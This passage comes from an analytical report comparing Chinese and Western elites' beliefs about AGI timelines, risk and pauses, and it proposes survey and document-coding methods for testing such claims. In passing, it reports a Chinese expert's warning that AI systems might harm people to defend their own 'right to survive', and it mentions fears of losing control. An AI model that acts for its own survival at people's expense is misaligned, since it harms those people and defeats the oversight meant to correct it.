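| Near | Researchers educated in Asia, 2023 | 11 years earlier than other researchers | Grace and colleagues |
| Dangerous | Honoured scientists in China, 2021 | 72% say strong AI poses an existential risk | Zeng and Sun |
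| Dangerous | Researchers educated in Asia, 2023 | Median 10% chance of extinction | Grace and colleagues |
| Dangerous | 1,028 elite students, 2024 | 17% see a threat to the human race | Corvino and Li |
| Policy | 566 people in China, 2023 | 33% support a pause | Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence |
| Policy | 1,028 elite students, 2024 | 35% support a pause | Corvino and Li |

The results on danger differ most, partly because the 2021 question was about strong AI, so people who doubted that it would ever exist could still call it dangerous. The students were asked about AI in general, and only half of them expected it to surpass people. If 68% of that half had considered such AI an existential risk, as in the 2021 survey, about 34% of all the students would have seen a threat, but the actual figure was half that. The rest of the difference could come from asking about worry instead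 of risk, from Zeng's recruitment through friends, or from a real difference between the groups.

But support for a pause was almost the same in both surveys. More students opposed one, 43% compared with 31% of the 2023 respondents, but the 2023 respondents could also answer that a pause wouldn't work, and 30% did.

The evidence on timing is the weakest guide to what Chinese scientists think now. It comes from conference authors, many of whom had left Asia, and from a few dozen scientists who answered before ChatGPT existed. Forecasts can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the international survey, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. That shift was larger than the 2023 gap between Asia and the other regions.

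## Comparisons of Chinese and Western elites made so far

No known survey has put the same questions about AGI to both Chinese and Western leaders, so most comparisons come from analysts who read plans, speeches and research papers. Some analysts think China is putting applications first and not racing to AGI, while others think AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. The two camps disagree about fewer facts than their headlines suggest, and both tend to compare China with a handful of American companies.

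### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. In their account, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for energy infrastructure, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data.

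The claim about the advisers is the most important and the hardest to check, because readers have to trust the authors' knowledge of these people. At least one scientist with access to the leadership takes AGI seriously. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. For Zheng, AGI means machines that sense, act on and adjust to their physical and social surroundings. But Zheng could hold this view of what AGI is and still think it is decades away.

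ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025 ended with a verdict for the sceptic, mainly because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. In response to the Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan into AI over five years, the sceptic said that this came to $28 billion a year, against an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The bank's money would also cover robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. How the money is spread is better evidence than the total, since a bank that expected AGI soon would have little reason to include new materials.

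Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He thinks China is competing instead to make models efficient, get people to use them and build AI into physical machines. The robot maker Unitree, for example, said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Chan also called China's chip programme "Manhattan Project-like". This supports his argument, because it shows that Beijing will run a crash programme for a technology it considers vital, and Beijing has announced none for AGI. Someone who thinks China is racing to build AGI could reply that chips are the first thing an AGI programme would need.

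### The case that AGI is central

The best counterargument is that China can pursue both adoption and AGI. The Jamestown Foundation calls frontier research and wide deployment two "inseparable" pillars of Chinese strategy. It says research gives the state control of core technology, while deployment brings growth and public support. If so, the AI+ policy is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

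Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, praised China for concentrating on applications. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, and is funding several routes to it. A factory robot can serve both aims, because it does useful work and also collects the physical experience that many Chinese scientists think AGI needs. The economist Diana Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it*, also thinks China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time.

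CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* looked for work related to AGI in Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but the analysts found enough research on possible precursors of AGI to conclude that China's claims to be pursuing it were genuine. This is good evidence about the scientists but weaker evidence about the Politburo, because the scientists might have done the same research whatever the Politburo thought.

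Jamestown's evidence from policy documents is weaker than its main argument. It quotes the 2017 AI plan, which included "data-driven" mathematical models and theory of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This quotation is useful because it shows that the 2026 five-year plan was not the first major national plan to use the phrase, contrary to what Trivium China had suggested. But Jamestown then contradicts the quotation by saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the phrase.

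It also treats a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as the moment AGI entered national industrial strategy. The phrase it quotes from the meeting, 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models"), is the five-year plan's term for systems like ChatGPT, not its term for general AI. It cites Eddie Wu's belief in AGI as a sign of what "the Party-state" believes, although Wu runs a company.

The local evidence has a similar problem, because the "general AI" competitions held in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were about applications and show mainly that the phrase had become fashionable. Inner Mongolia's drew over 120 enterprises, and Anhui's drew more than 300 teams. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles. Qian advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to first specify what they mean by "AGI" and which people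 they mean by "China".

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "race"

The two camps agree on more than they seem to:

| Question | "China is not racing" | "AGI is central" | Is this a dispute about facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do some Chinese companies want AGI? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the state fund research on AGI? | Yes, on a modest scale | Yes, by several routes | Only about the scale |
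| Does adoption come first? | Yes | It ranks equally with frontier research | Yes |
| Is there a crash programme? | No | State support is broad and coordinated | Mostly about what to call it |
| Do top leaders think AGI is within reach? | There is no clear evidence that they do | Yes, since about 2025 | Yes |

The last question matters most for understanding what the leaders believe, and neither side has direct evidence. Jamestown infers the leaders' view from general phrases, such as Xi's call in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI, which he could say about any important technology.

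Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "race". A government that funds five routes to AGI at moderate cost, without a deadline, is pursuing AGI but not racing for it in the ordinary sense. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article and CSET's reply to Schmidt and Shanahan could therefore both be largely right.

The word "race" misleads in other ways too. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast, Chan said that the idea of an AI race "flattens everything". But after Kimi K3 came out in July, he spoke in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* of a race between the US and China and a "contest between nations". He meant a contest for power and influence, which is compatible with his view on AGI, but sorting analysts by their use of "race" would place him among both those who accept the idea and those who reject it.

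Talk of a race is not only American. R. David Edelman said in the same podcast that the idea is more "baked into" Chinese policy, while in Washington it is more often a justification for policies that people want anyway. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an academic called the competition a "knockout game" for China. The academic was worried about a decline in Chinese power, and people can worry about that without expecting AGI.

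### Who changed their minds in 2026

Qian describes a "thank god" instinct among people who follow Chinese AI. They were relieved that China saw AI as a driver of economic growth, because this gave the US time to extend its lead or gave safety research time to catch up. Qian, who describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", found this view harder to defend by spring 2026, partly because of the five-year plan's clause on general AI and partly because more Chinese scientists saw self-improvement as a way to reach AGI.

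Qian also argues that Chinese researchers imagine a different route. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, described it as a loop in which a model perceives the world, predicts what will happen, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. This is slower than the American idea of AI rewriting its own software, because a robot has to wait for things to happen in the physical world. The theory suits a country with many robots and few chips, and Qian thinks American theories likewise suit American strengths.

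Western analysts who search for American terms such as "recursive self-improvement" can miss relevant Chinese work. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai said its system had found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days, but neither used that term.

But the contrast between Chinese robots and American software has weakened since Qian wrote. By September, Z.ai was raising money for models that train themselves without robots.

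That month Thompson, who had consulted a dozen specialists, also reported that the old certainty was weakening. One reason was a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May, in which Liang Wenfeng told investors that he was devoted to building AGI. Private remarks are usually more candid than public ones, but Liang was speaking to investors and may have had reason to overstate his commitment. Martin Chorzempa thought Chinese firms believed in AGI more than most people realised, and told Thompson that this view made him an outlier. In his view these firms see themselves as fast followers and expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security for them. That would explain how a company could expect AGI and still spend little on safety.

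Nearly all the evidence behind these changes of mind is about companies and scientists. The only new evidence about the top political leaders is one clause in the five-year plan and the less authoritative warning in *Qiushi*.

### The 2024 review of statements on extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin compared Chinese and American statements about extreme AI risks. They first searched for *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence") and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They favoured officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. Their American search was similar, but focused on policymakers and statements to government bodies such as Congress.

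The comparison found concerns about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control in both Chinese and American texts. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In Washington, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee that loss of control could come in as little as a few years. Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. The main differences were that the Chinese texts also covered content that violates "core socialist values", while the American texts covered the work of the US AI Safety Institute.

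The review shows that informed people in both countries have expressed these fears, but not how common the fears are, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. If 2% of Chinese experts and 60% of American experts feared extinction, the same search could still find half a dozen alarming quotations from each country. Wasil and Durgin say that their method was subjective and that the review leaves out private discussions.

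The two lists also draw on different kinds of sources. Four of the seven Chinese examples on safety come from scientists and three from a single standards document. Three of the five American examples come from members of Congress, one from Dario Amodei and one from Bengio. None of the American examples mentions an intelligence explosion, although the review's summary lists it as a concern of experts in both countries.

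### What Western leaders and experts believe

People who compare China with the West often assume that Western elites expect AGI soon and fear it. This fairly describes some American company heads. Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%.

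On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The essay also proposes a legal "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

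Delaying costs money, so a delay is better evidence of belief than an essay. But this delay was short, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause and a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even the most worried Americans disagree about what to do, and much of their disagreement is about China.

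Outside these companies, expectations are more modest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. These dates are close to that of Huang Tiejun, who said in 2024 that AGI was 20 years away. The definitions differ, but comparing Huang with this panel would suggest hardly any gap between China and the West.

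*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The other 97% may also take the risk seriously, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about unemployment. But if a Chinese survey had produced the same 3%, many people would have taken it as proof that China doesn't take existential risk seriously.

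In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose their three main concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by concentration of power and disinformation. The Chinese security minister's September essay put deepfakes, influence operations and cyberattacks at the top. On this evidence, experts' concerns are closer to Beijing's fears than to those of Silicon Valley, with which the Straits Times column contrasts them.

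Western experts also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the risk of catastrophe from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it. In policy circles, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* defended the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China on the grounds that AI progress seemed to have plateaued. Advances in 2026 have since undermined that premise.

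Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares the views of staff at one American company with those of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 39% of the adults did. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how much progress they expected.

### Trump's remarks in autumn 2026

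President Trump is even harder to classify than the experts. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that covers AI in general despite its name. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The next day he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to jacquesthibs.

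An analyst could use the September remark to argue that the American president dismisses existential risk, or the November ones to argue that he takes some dangers seriously. None of these remarks includes a forecast of AGI. An analyst in Beijing who judged American beliefs by them alone, as many Westerners judge Chinese beliefs by Xi's speeches, might conclude that America is not "AGI-pilled" either.

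### A few laboratories against a whole state

Many comparisons set the heads of American laboratories against "China". In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) collects essays by the leaders of American laboratories and concludes that China is not writing the same ones. Yet Tang Jie's letter to his staff covers self-improvement, superintelligence and alignment, much as the American essays do. Matt Sheehan also compared unlike groups for Thompson when he contrasted how "everybody" in the US sees AI with how China's "political leadership", a few dozen officials, sees it.

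The four elite groups look different when each is compared with its own counterpart:

| Group | China | United States and other Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Top political leaders | Xi compares AI to electricity and the internet, and wants it under human control | Trump says AI may be "bigger than the internet", and both dismisses its dangers and accepts guardrails |
| Officials and advisers | Most advisers reportedly doubt that AGI is near | Cabinet members say the US must not lose to China |
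| Leading scientists | Some warn of catastrophe, and Huang expects AGI in the 2040s | Some warn of catastrophe, and a panel's median date is 2050 |
| Heads of AI companies | Liang, Wu and Tang aim for AGI, while Robin Li has called it distant | Amodei and Altman expect AGI within years and want limits on it |

The rows for political leaders and scientists show much smaller differences than the usual comparison does. Officials differ more, at least in public, because American officials talk about the consequences of losing. The "Western" column is mostly American. The few European views reported in interviews with researchers were closer to the scepticism that people attribute to China.

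Chinese and Western company heads differ most clearly over slowing down. No Chinese company head is known to have delayed training a model for safety. This may reflect a difference in belief, but the companies are also in different competitive positions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic can pause for six weeks and still be ahead of Moonshot, whereas Moonshot would fall further behind if it paused, even if its founder were just as worried.

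## How to test a claim that the two elites differ

The claim "Chinese elites do not believe in the singularity" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which elites, what they would have to believe, by what date, or compared with whom. Its defenders can therefore explain away any counterexample. If a company head predicts AGI, the defenders can say they meant officials, and if an official predicts it, they can say AGI isn't the singularity.

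### From a slogan to testable claims

"Singularity" is the least useful word in the claim, because answers to a question about it would partly reflect whether respondents have read Ray Kurzweil. The closest substitute that people can put a date on is AI that does AI research without human help. Using it turns the slogan into several claims that could be proved wrong. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but researchers should fix them in advance so that nobody can later present a three-point gap as confirmation.

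| Group | Belief | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top political leaders | Policy | By the end of 2030 the US government, but not China's, will have announced a programme to build AGI with a budget and a deadline |
| Officials and advisers | Near | The median Chinese adviser dates AGI at least five years later than the median American adviser |
| Leading scientists | Dangerous | The share who put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at 5% or more is at least 15 points lower in China |
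| Heads of AI companies | Near | Fewer Chinese than American company heads see an even chance by 2035 of AI that does all AI research itself |

Some of these claims could be true and others false, because people who hold one of the underlying beliefs don't always hold the others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both.

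The same profession can also look alarmed or dismissive depending on the survey question. In one survey, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but about 55% of those who answered another question thought people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Comparing one country's answers to the first question with another country's answers to the second would show a big difference that didn't exist.

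### Asking the same question in two languages

In a matched survey, researchers ask the same kind of people in both countries the same questions. The answers can be compared only if the questions mean the same thing to both groups, a condition called measurement equivalence.

Researchers usually check a survey translation by back-translation. One translator puts the English questionnaire into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the original, puts it back into English. The researchers then look for differences between the two English versions. This check can miss differences in how respondents understand "AGI". If the first translator writes *tongyong rengong zhineng* and the second turns it back into "AGI", the English versions match. But a Chinese official who reads the phrase as "general-purpose AI" may answer that it arrived with ChatGPT.

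It is safer to describe an ability and leave out the label. A questionnaire could use a short scenario like this one:

> A company's AI systems work for a year without help from any employee. They choose the experiments, write the code and train a new model that is better than any model people have built.

Respondents would then say whether this could ever happen, by what year it has a 50% chance of happening, how likely people would be to lose control of the new model, and whether their government should prioritize getting there first. Each question covers one of the four beliefs.

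Researchers could also ask a random half of the respondents in each country about the scenario and the other half about "AGI". If answers differ between the countries only in the "AGI" half, respondents in the two countries probably understand the word differently.

In a small comparison of China and Germany, Brauner and colleagues asked each participant to rate 15 of 71 scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI raising living standards or seeing humans as a threat. Native speakers translated the survey. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants gave the scenarios an average value of about +20 and the Germans −12, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the scenarios were. If the survey had asked only how people felt about AI, readers could easily have mistaken the difference in feelings for a difference in expectations.

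Even that result may partly reflect who took part, since most of the Chinese participants were women and most of the Germans were men. The Chinese group also had more postgraduate degrees.

Answers such as "very worried" are also hard to compare, because people may use the same words for different degrees of worry. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed asking respondents to rate both themselves and invented people on the same scale, a technique called anchoring vignettes. In their best-known example, Chinese respondents claimed to have more say in government than Mexican respondents did. But the Chinese respondents also had a lower standard for what counted as having a say, and the order reversed once the researchers corrected for this.

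A survey on AI could describe Ms Chen, who sees a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, and ask how worried she is. If Americans mostly answer "slightly" and Chinese respondents "very", their answers about their own worry aren't comparable without a correction. The correction assumes that people judge Ms Chen by the standard they apply to themselves. Researchers can also use vignettes like this one in a pilot survey to find questions whose answers aren't comparable between the groups, much as *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for crossnational incomparability of survey measures* does for political questions in nine European countries.

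### Choosing whom to ask

The people surveyed have to be comparable, as well as the questions. One fair rule for choosing AI scientists would be to invite everyone who works in either country and has recently published at the same leading conferences, regardless of where they studied. Researchers could find advisers through the membership lists of official AI committees, and could invite the chief executive of every company that has trained a model above a certain size.

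Many of these people won't reply. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that those who answered had lower h-indexes, a measure of output and citations, than those who didn't. Surveys may therefore miss the prominent scientists who make up the elite. If famous scientists refuse more often in one country than in the other, that alone could make the two elites' answers differ. Researchers should publish the response rate for each country and compare the people who answered with those who refused.

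No sampling rule will get Politburo members to fill in a questionnaire. For top political leaders, the only practical tests use documents and behaviour.

### How many people a direct question needs

Suppose that half of American AI scientists expect the scenario to happen by 2035, but only 35% of Chinese ones do. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. The number of people they need in each country is:

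n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two shares are p₁ and p₂. With 0.50 and 0.35, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

A survey of 167 scientists per country is feasible. It would take about 1,100 to 1,700 invitations in each country at the 10–15% response rates of recent surveys of AI experts. Only 63 honoured Chinese scientists answered the 2021 survey, so even a comparison with a similar American survey would probably have missed a gap of this size.

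Small elites are easier to survey directly in one respect, since a smaller sample is enough. If a country has only 200 leading AI scientists, a random sample of about 92 gives the same precision as a sample of 167 from a very large population, because it covers nearly half the group.

### How list experiments hide answers

Direct questions work badly if people are afraid to answer honestly. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, compared direct questions with list experiments in China and estimated self-censorship about the regime at 16 to 22 percentage points. They warn that comparisons between countries can be biased if people falsify their answers more under one kind of regime than another. A bias of that size in China alone could create or hide a 15-point gap between the two elites.

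A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to reveal whether they hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group reads three harmless statements, perhaps about using AI at work, and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "My country should slow down its most advanced AI research." If people in the first group agree with 1.60 statements on average and those in the second with 1.95, about 35% of people agree with the sensitive one.

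Anyone who agrees with every statement reveals their view of the sensitive one. Researchers reduce this risk by choosing a set of harmless statements that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject. Respondents also have to answer truthfully, and adding the sensitive statement must not change how they judge the others.

The main drawback of a list experiment is that its estimates are imprecise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that they typically have about 14 times the variance of estimates from a direct question, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add random variation to the counts.

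Comparing two countries makes this worse, because the estimated gap depends on four averages, one for each group in each country. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × 4 × 1² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 1,394

That is 2,788 people per country, compared with 167 for a direct question. Most elites don't have that many members. Even if all 200 leading scientists in each country took part, the margin of error on the gap would be about 39 points either way.

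In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and each person sees the sensitive statement in only one of them. Blair and colleagues report that this halves the variance, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,394 people per country. In *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, Meng, Pan and Yang (2017) ran a list experiment with 1,377 provincial and city leaders in China, so the method is possible with local officials. It isn't possible with ministers or the heads of AI companies, because there are too few of them.

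### When self-censorship is likely

For small groups, a direct question is often better than a list experiment, which gives noisier estimates. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if self-censorship exceeds 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. The same formula gives thresholds of about 14 points for 167 respondents and about 22 points for 63.

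Whether questions about AGI meet these thresholds depends on what people fear. In the theory of Blair and colleagues, people misreport only if four conditions hold:

- They have some person or organisation in mind while answering.
- They think that this person or organisation could learn their answer.
- They think they know which answer it prefers.
- They expect to suffer in some way for giving a different one.

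A question about when AGI will arrive probably fails the third condition for Chinese scientists, because the Party has no settled line on timing. A question about slowing down meets it, because Beijing has publicly rejected American calls for a slowdown. Company heads in both countries, however, have to consider their investors, who have a clear preference about timing. Researchers could therefore ask scientists about dates directly and save list experiments for questions about policy.

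The wording matters too. Blair and colleagues describe a survey in Kenya that used both a list experiment and a direct question. The two methods gave similar figures for how many people had received money from politicians, but the list experiment gave a much higher figure for how many had voted for a politician because of the money. Similarly, a Chinese adviser might freely say that AI is dangerous but not that Beijing is handling it badly.

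A survey result can hold even when respondents censor themselves. *Making the List* (2022) found that Chinese respondents overreported their trust in the government, but that a majority still trusted the central government when a list experiment hid their individual answers.

Self-censorship within a sample is harder to correct for. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier Chinese studies and found that better-educated and richer people were less likely to refuse a sensitive question but more likely to falsify their answer. A high response rate from an elite is therefore not evidence that its members answered honestly.

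Li and colleagues also show how falsified answers can create a false pattern. When asked directly, people who benefited from expanded social welfare appeared to trust local officials more. In a list experiment, the connection disappeared or reversed. Similarly, if Chinese advisers with government posts seemed less worried about AI than those without, the reason could be that they were less free to express worry.

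### Comparing documents of equal rank

Documents are the best evidence about people who don't answer surveys, but the choice of documents can decide the result. A fair comparison has to include documents that don't mention AGI, which Wasil and Durgin's search left out.

Researchers should therefore choose the documents before reading them. They might take every national AI strategy, every speech on AI by a head of government, and every annual letter from a large AI company over the same three years. Some Chinese texts, such as the Party journal *Qiushi* and the five-year plans, have no American counterpart. Leaving these out of the main comparison is better than comparing a Party journal with a senator's interview.

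The people who classify the texts, known as coders, shouldn't know which country each text comes from. A coder who expects Chinese officials to care only about factories may read an ambiguous sentence that way. The procedure could be:

1. Translate every text into one language, and replace both "AGI" and *tongyong rengong zhineng* with "general AI".
2. Remove the names of people, places, parties and companies.
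3. Have two coders separately record what abilities the text describes, by what date, with what dangers, and what action it proposes.
4. Ask the coders to guess the country.

If raters correctly guess whether a text is Chinese or Western far more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Phrases such as "core socialist values" will reveal the origin of some texts, and removing too many would destroy the meaning.

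The researchers also need to check how much more often the coders agree than they would by chance. If only a tenth of the texts mention extinction, two coders who each picked a tenth at random would agree on 82% of them, so a reported agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

This design corrects for selective reading but not for secrecy, because it compares only what the two elites publish, and a government can act on a belief without publishing it.

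### Forecasts that somebody can score

Scoring forecasts gives forecasters a reason to be honest. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose researchers ask whether an independent evaluator will confirm by the end of 2029 that AI systems designed and trained a leading model without human help. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if an evaluator confirms it by then and 0.49 if none does.

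Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. A person who really believes 70% and says so expects an average score of 0.21:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If the same person says 90% to impress investors, the expected score is 0.25:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

A small prize for accurate forecasts might change a student's answer, but not that of a chief executive with billions at stake. Keeping the forecasts private would help more, because investors couldn't see them.

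The comparison of the two elites depends on their forecasts, because the scores only measure who was right. The questions need the same wording in both countries, since AI researchers' answers can differ by more than a decade depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. This method works for beliefs about what is possible and near, but much less well for beliefs about danger, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

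### Predicting behaviour before it happens

Analysts can explain almost any behaviour afterwards, including spending on data centres. Predictions are more useful, provided they concern a choice for which the rival views imply different outcomes.

One such choice is how SMIC divides its capacity between phone chips and AI chips. An analyst might now put the chance that phones will still take more than a third of that capacity at the end of 2028 at 80% if Chinese leaders don't expect AGI soon, and 30% if they do. If phones do take more than a third, that favours the hypothesis that leaders don't expect AGI soon by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. If they don't, that favours the hypothesis that leaders do expect it by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. Writing the percentages down in advance prevents the analyst from claiming both outcomes as support for the same hypothesis.

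### Combining weak evidence

The 2.7 is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. An analyst can combine several findings by multiplying their ratios. The numbers in the next example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

The hypothesis is that China's top leaders expect AGI by 2035. The analyst begins with odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. The first finding is the science official Wu Zhaohui's call in 2024 to explore general AI by multiple paths, with a ratio of 1.2. The second is the similar clause in the five-year plan outline, with a ratio of 1.5. If the findings are independent, the new odds are:

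1/3 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.6

Odds of 0.6 to 1 are a probability of 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, so the hypothesis is still more likely false than true, even after two findings in its favour.

The two texts may not be independent either, because the same science officials could have drafted both. If so, the clause would be less surprising to someone who already knew about Wu's speech, and its ratio would be closer to 1.

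| Relationship between the two texts | Ratio for the clause, given the speech | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Some of the same drafters | 1.1 | 30.6% |
| The clause simply repeats the speech | 1.0 | 28.6% |

The error grows with the number of documents. Ten local plans that mention general AI, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 25% to 67% if ten offices had reached the same view separately. If nine of them copied the first, the plans would raise it only to 28.6%.

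Leaving out contrary evidence has a similar effect. If the absence of AGI from the 2026 Government Work Report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, including it lowers the probability from 37.5% to about 32%.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares three explanations for the apparent differences between China and the United States. In the first, Chinese elites expect AGI later than American elites do. In the second, both expect it equally soon, but Chinese elites have fewer chips and less freedom to speak. In the third, the main division in both countries is between the heads of AI companies and everyone else.

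| Test | Favours later expectations in China | Favours equal expectations but different circumstances | Favours a division between company heads and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched survey using scenarios | Chinese respondents give later dates in every group | Each group gives similar dates in both countries | Company heads give earlier dates than scientists and advisers in both countries |
| List experiment on slowing down AI | Hiding the answers changes little | Far more Chinese respondents support slowing down than admit it directly | Hiding the answers changes little |
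| Documents of equal rank, coded blind | Chinese texts give later dates or none, in public and in leaked private remarks | Public texts differ, but leaked private remarks are similar | Company texts resemble each other across countries, and so do government texts |
| Private forecasts with prizes | Chinese forecasters give lower probabilities | The two countries' probabilities are similar | Company staff give higher probabilities in both countries |
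| Use of chips once China has plenty | Phones and ordinary services keep a large share | Companies and the state both move chips to training the largest models | Companies build huge training clusters while the state keeps promoting industrial uses |
| A Chinese laboratory takes the lead | It carries on releasing models as before | It begins to delay or withhold models, with official support | It begins to delay or withhold models without official support |
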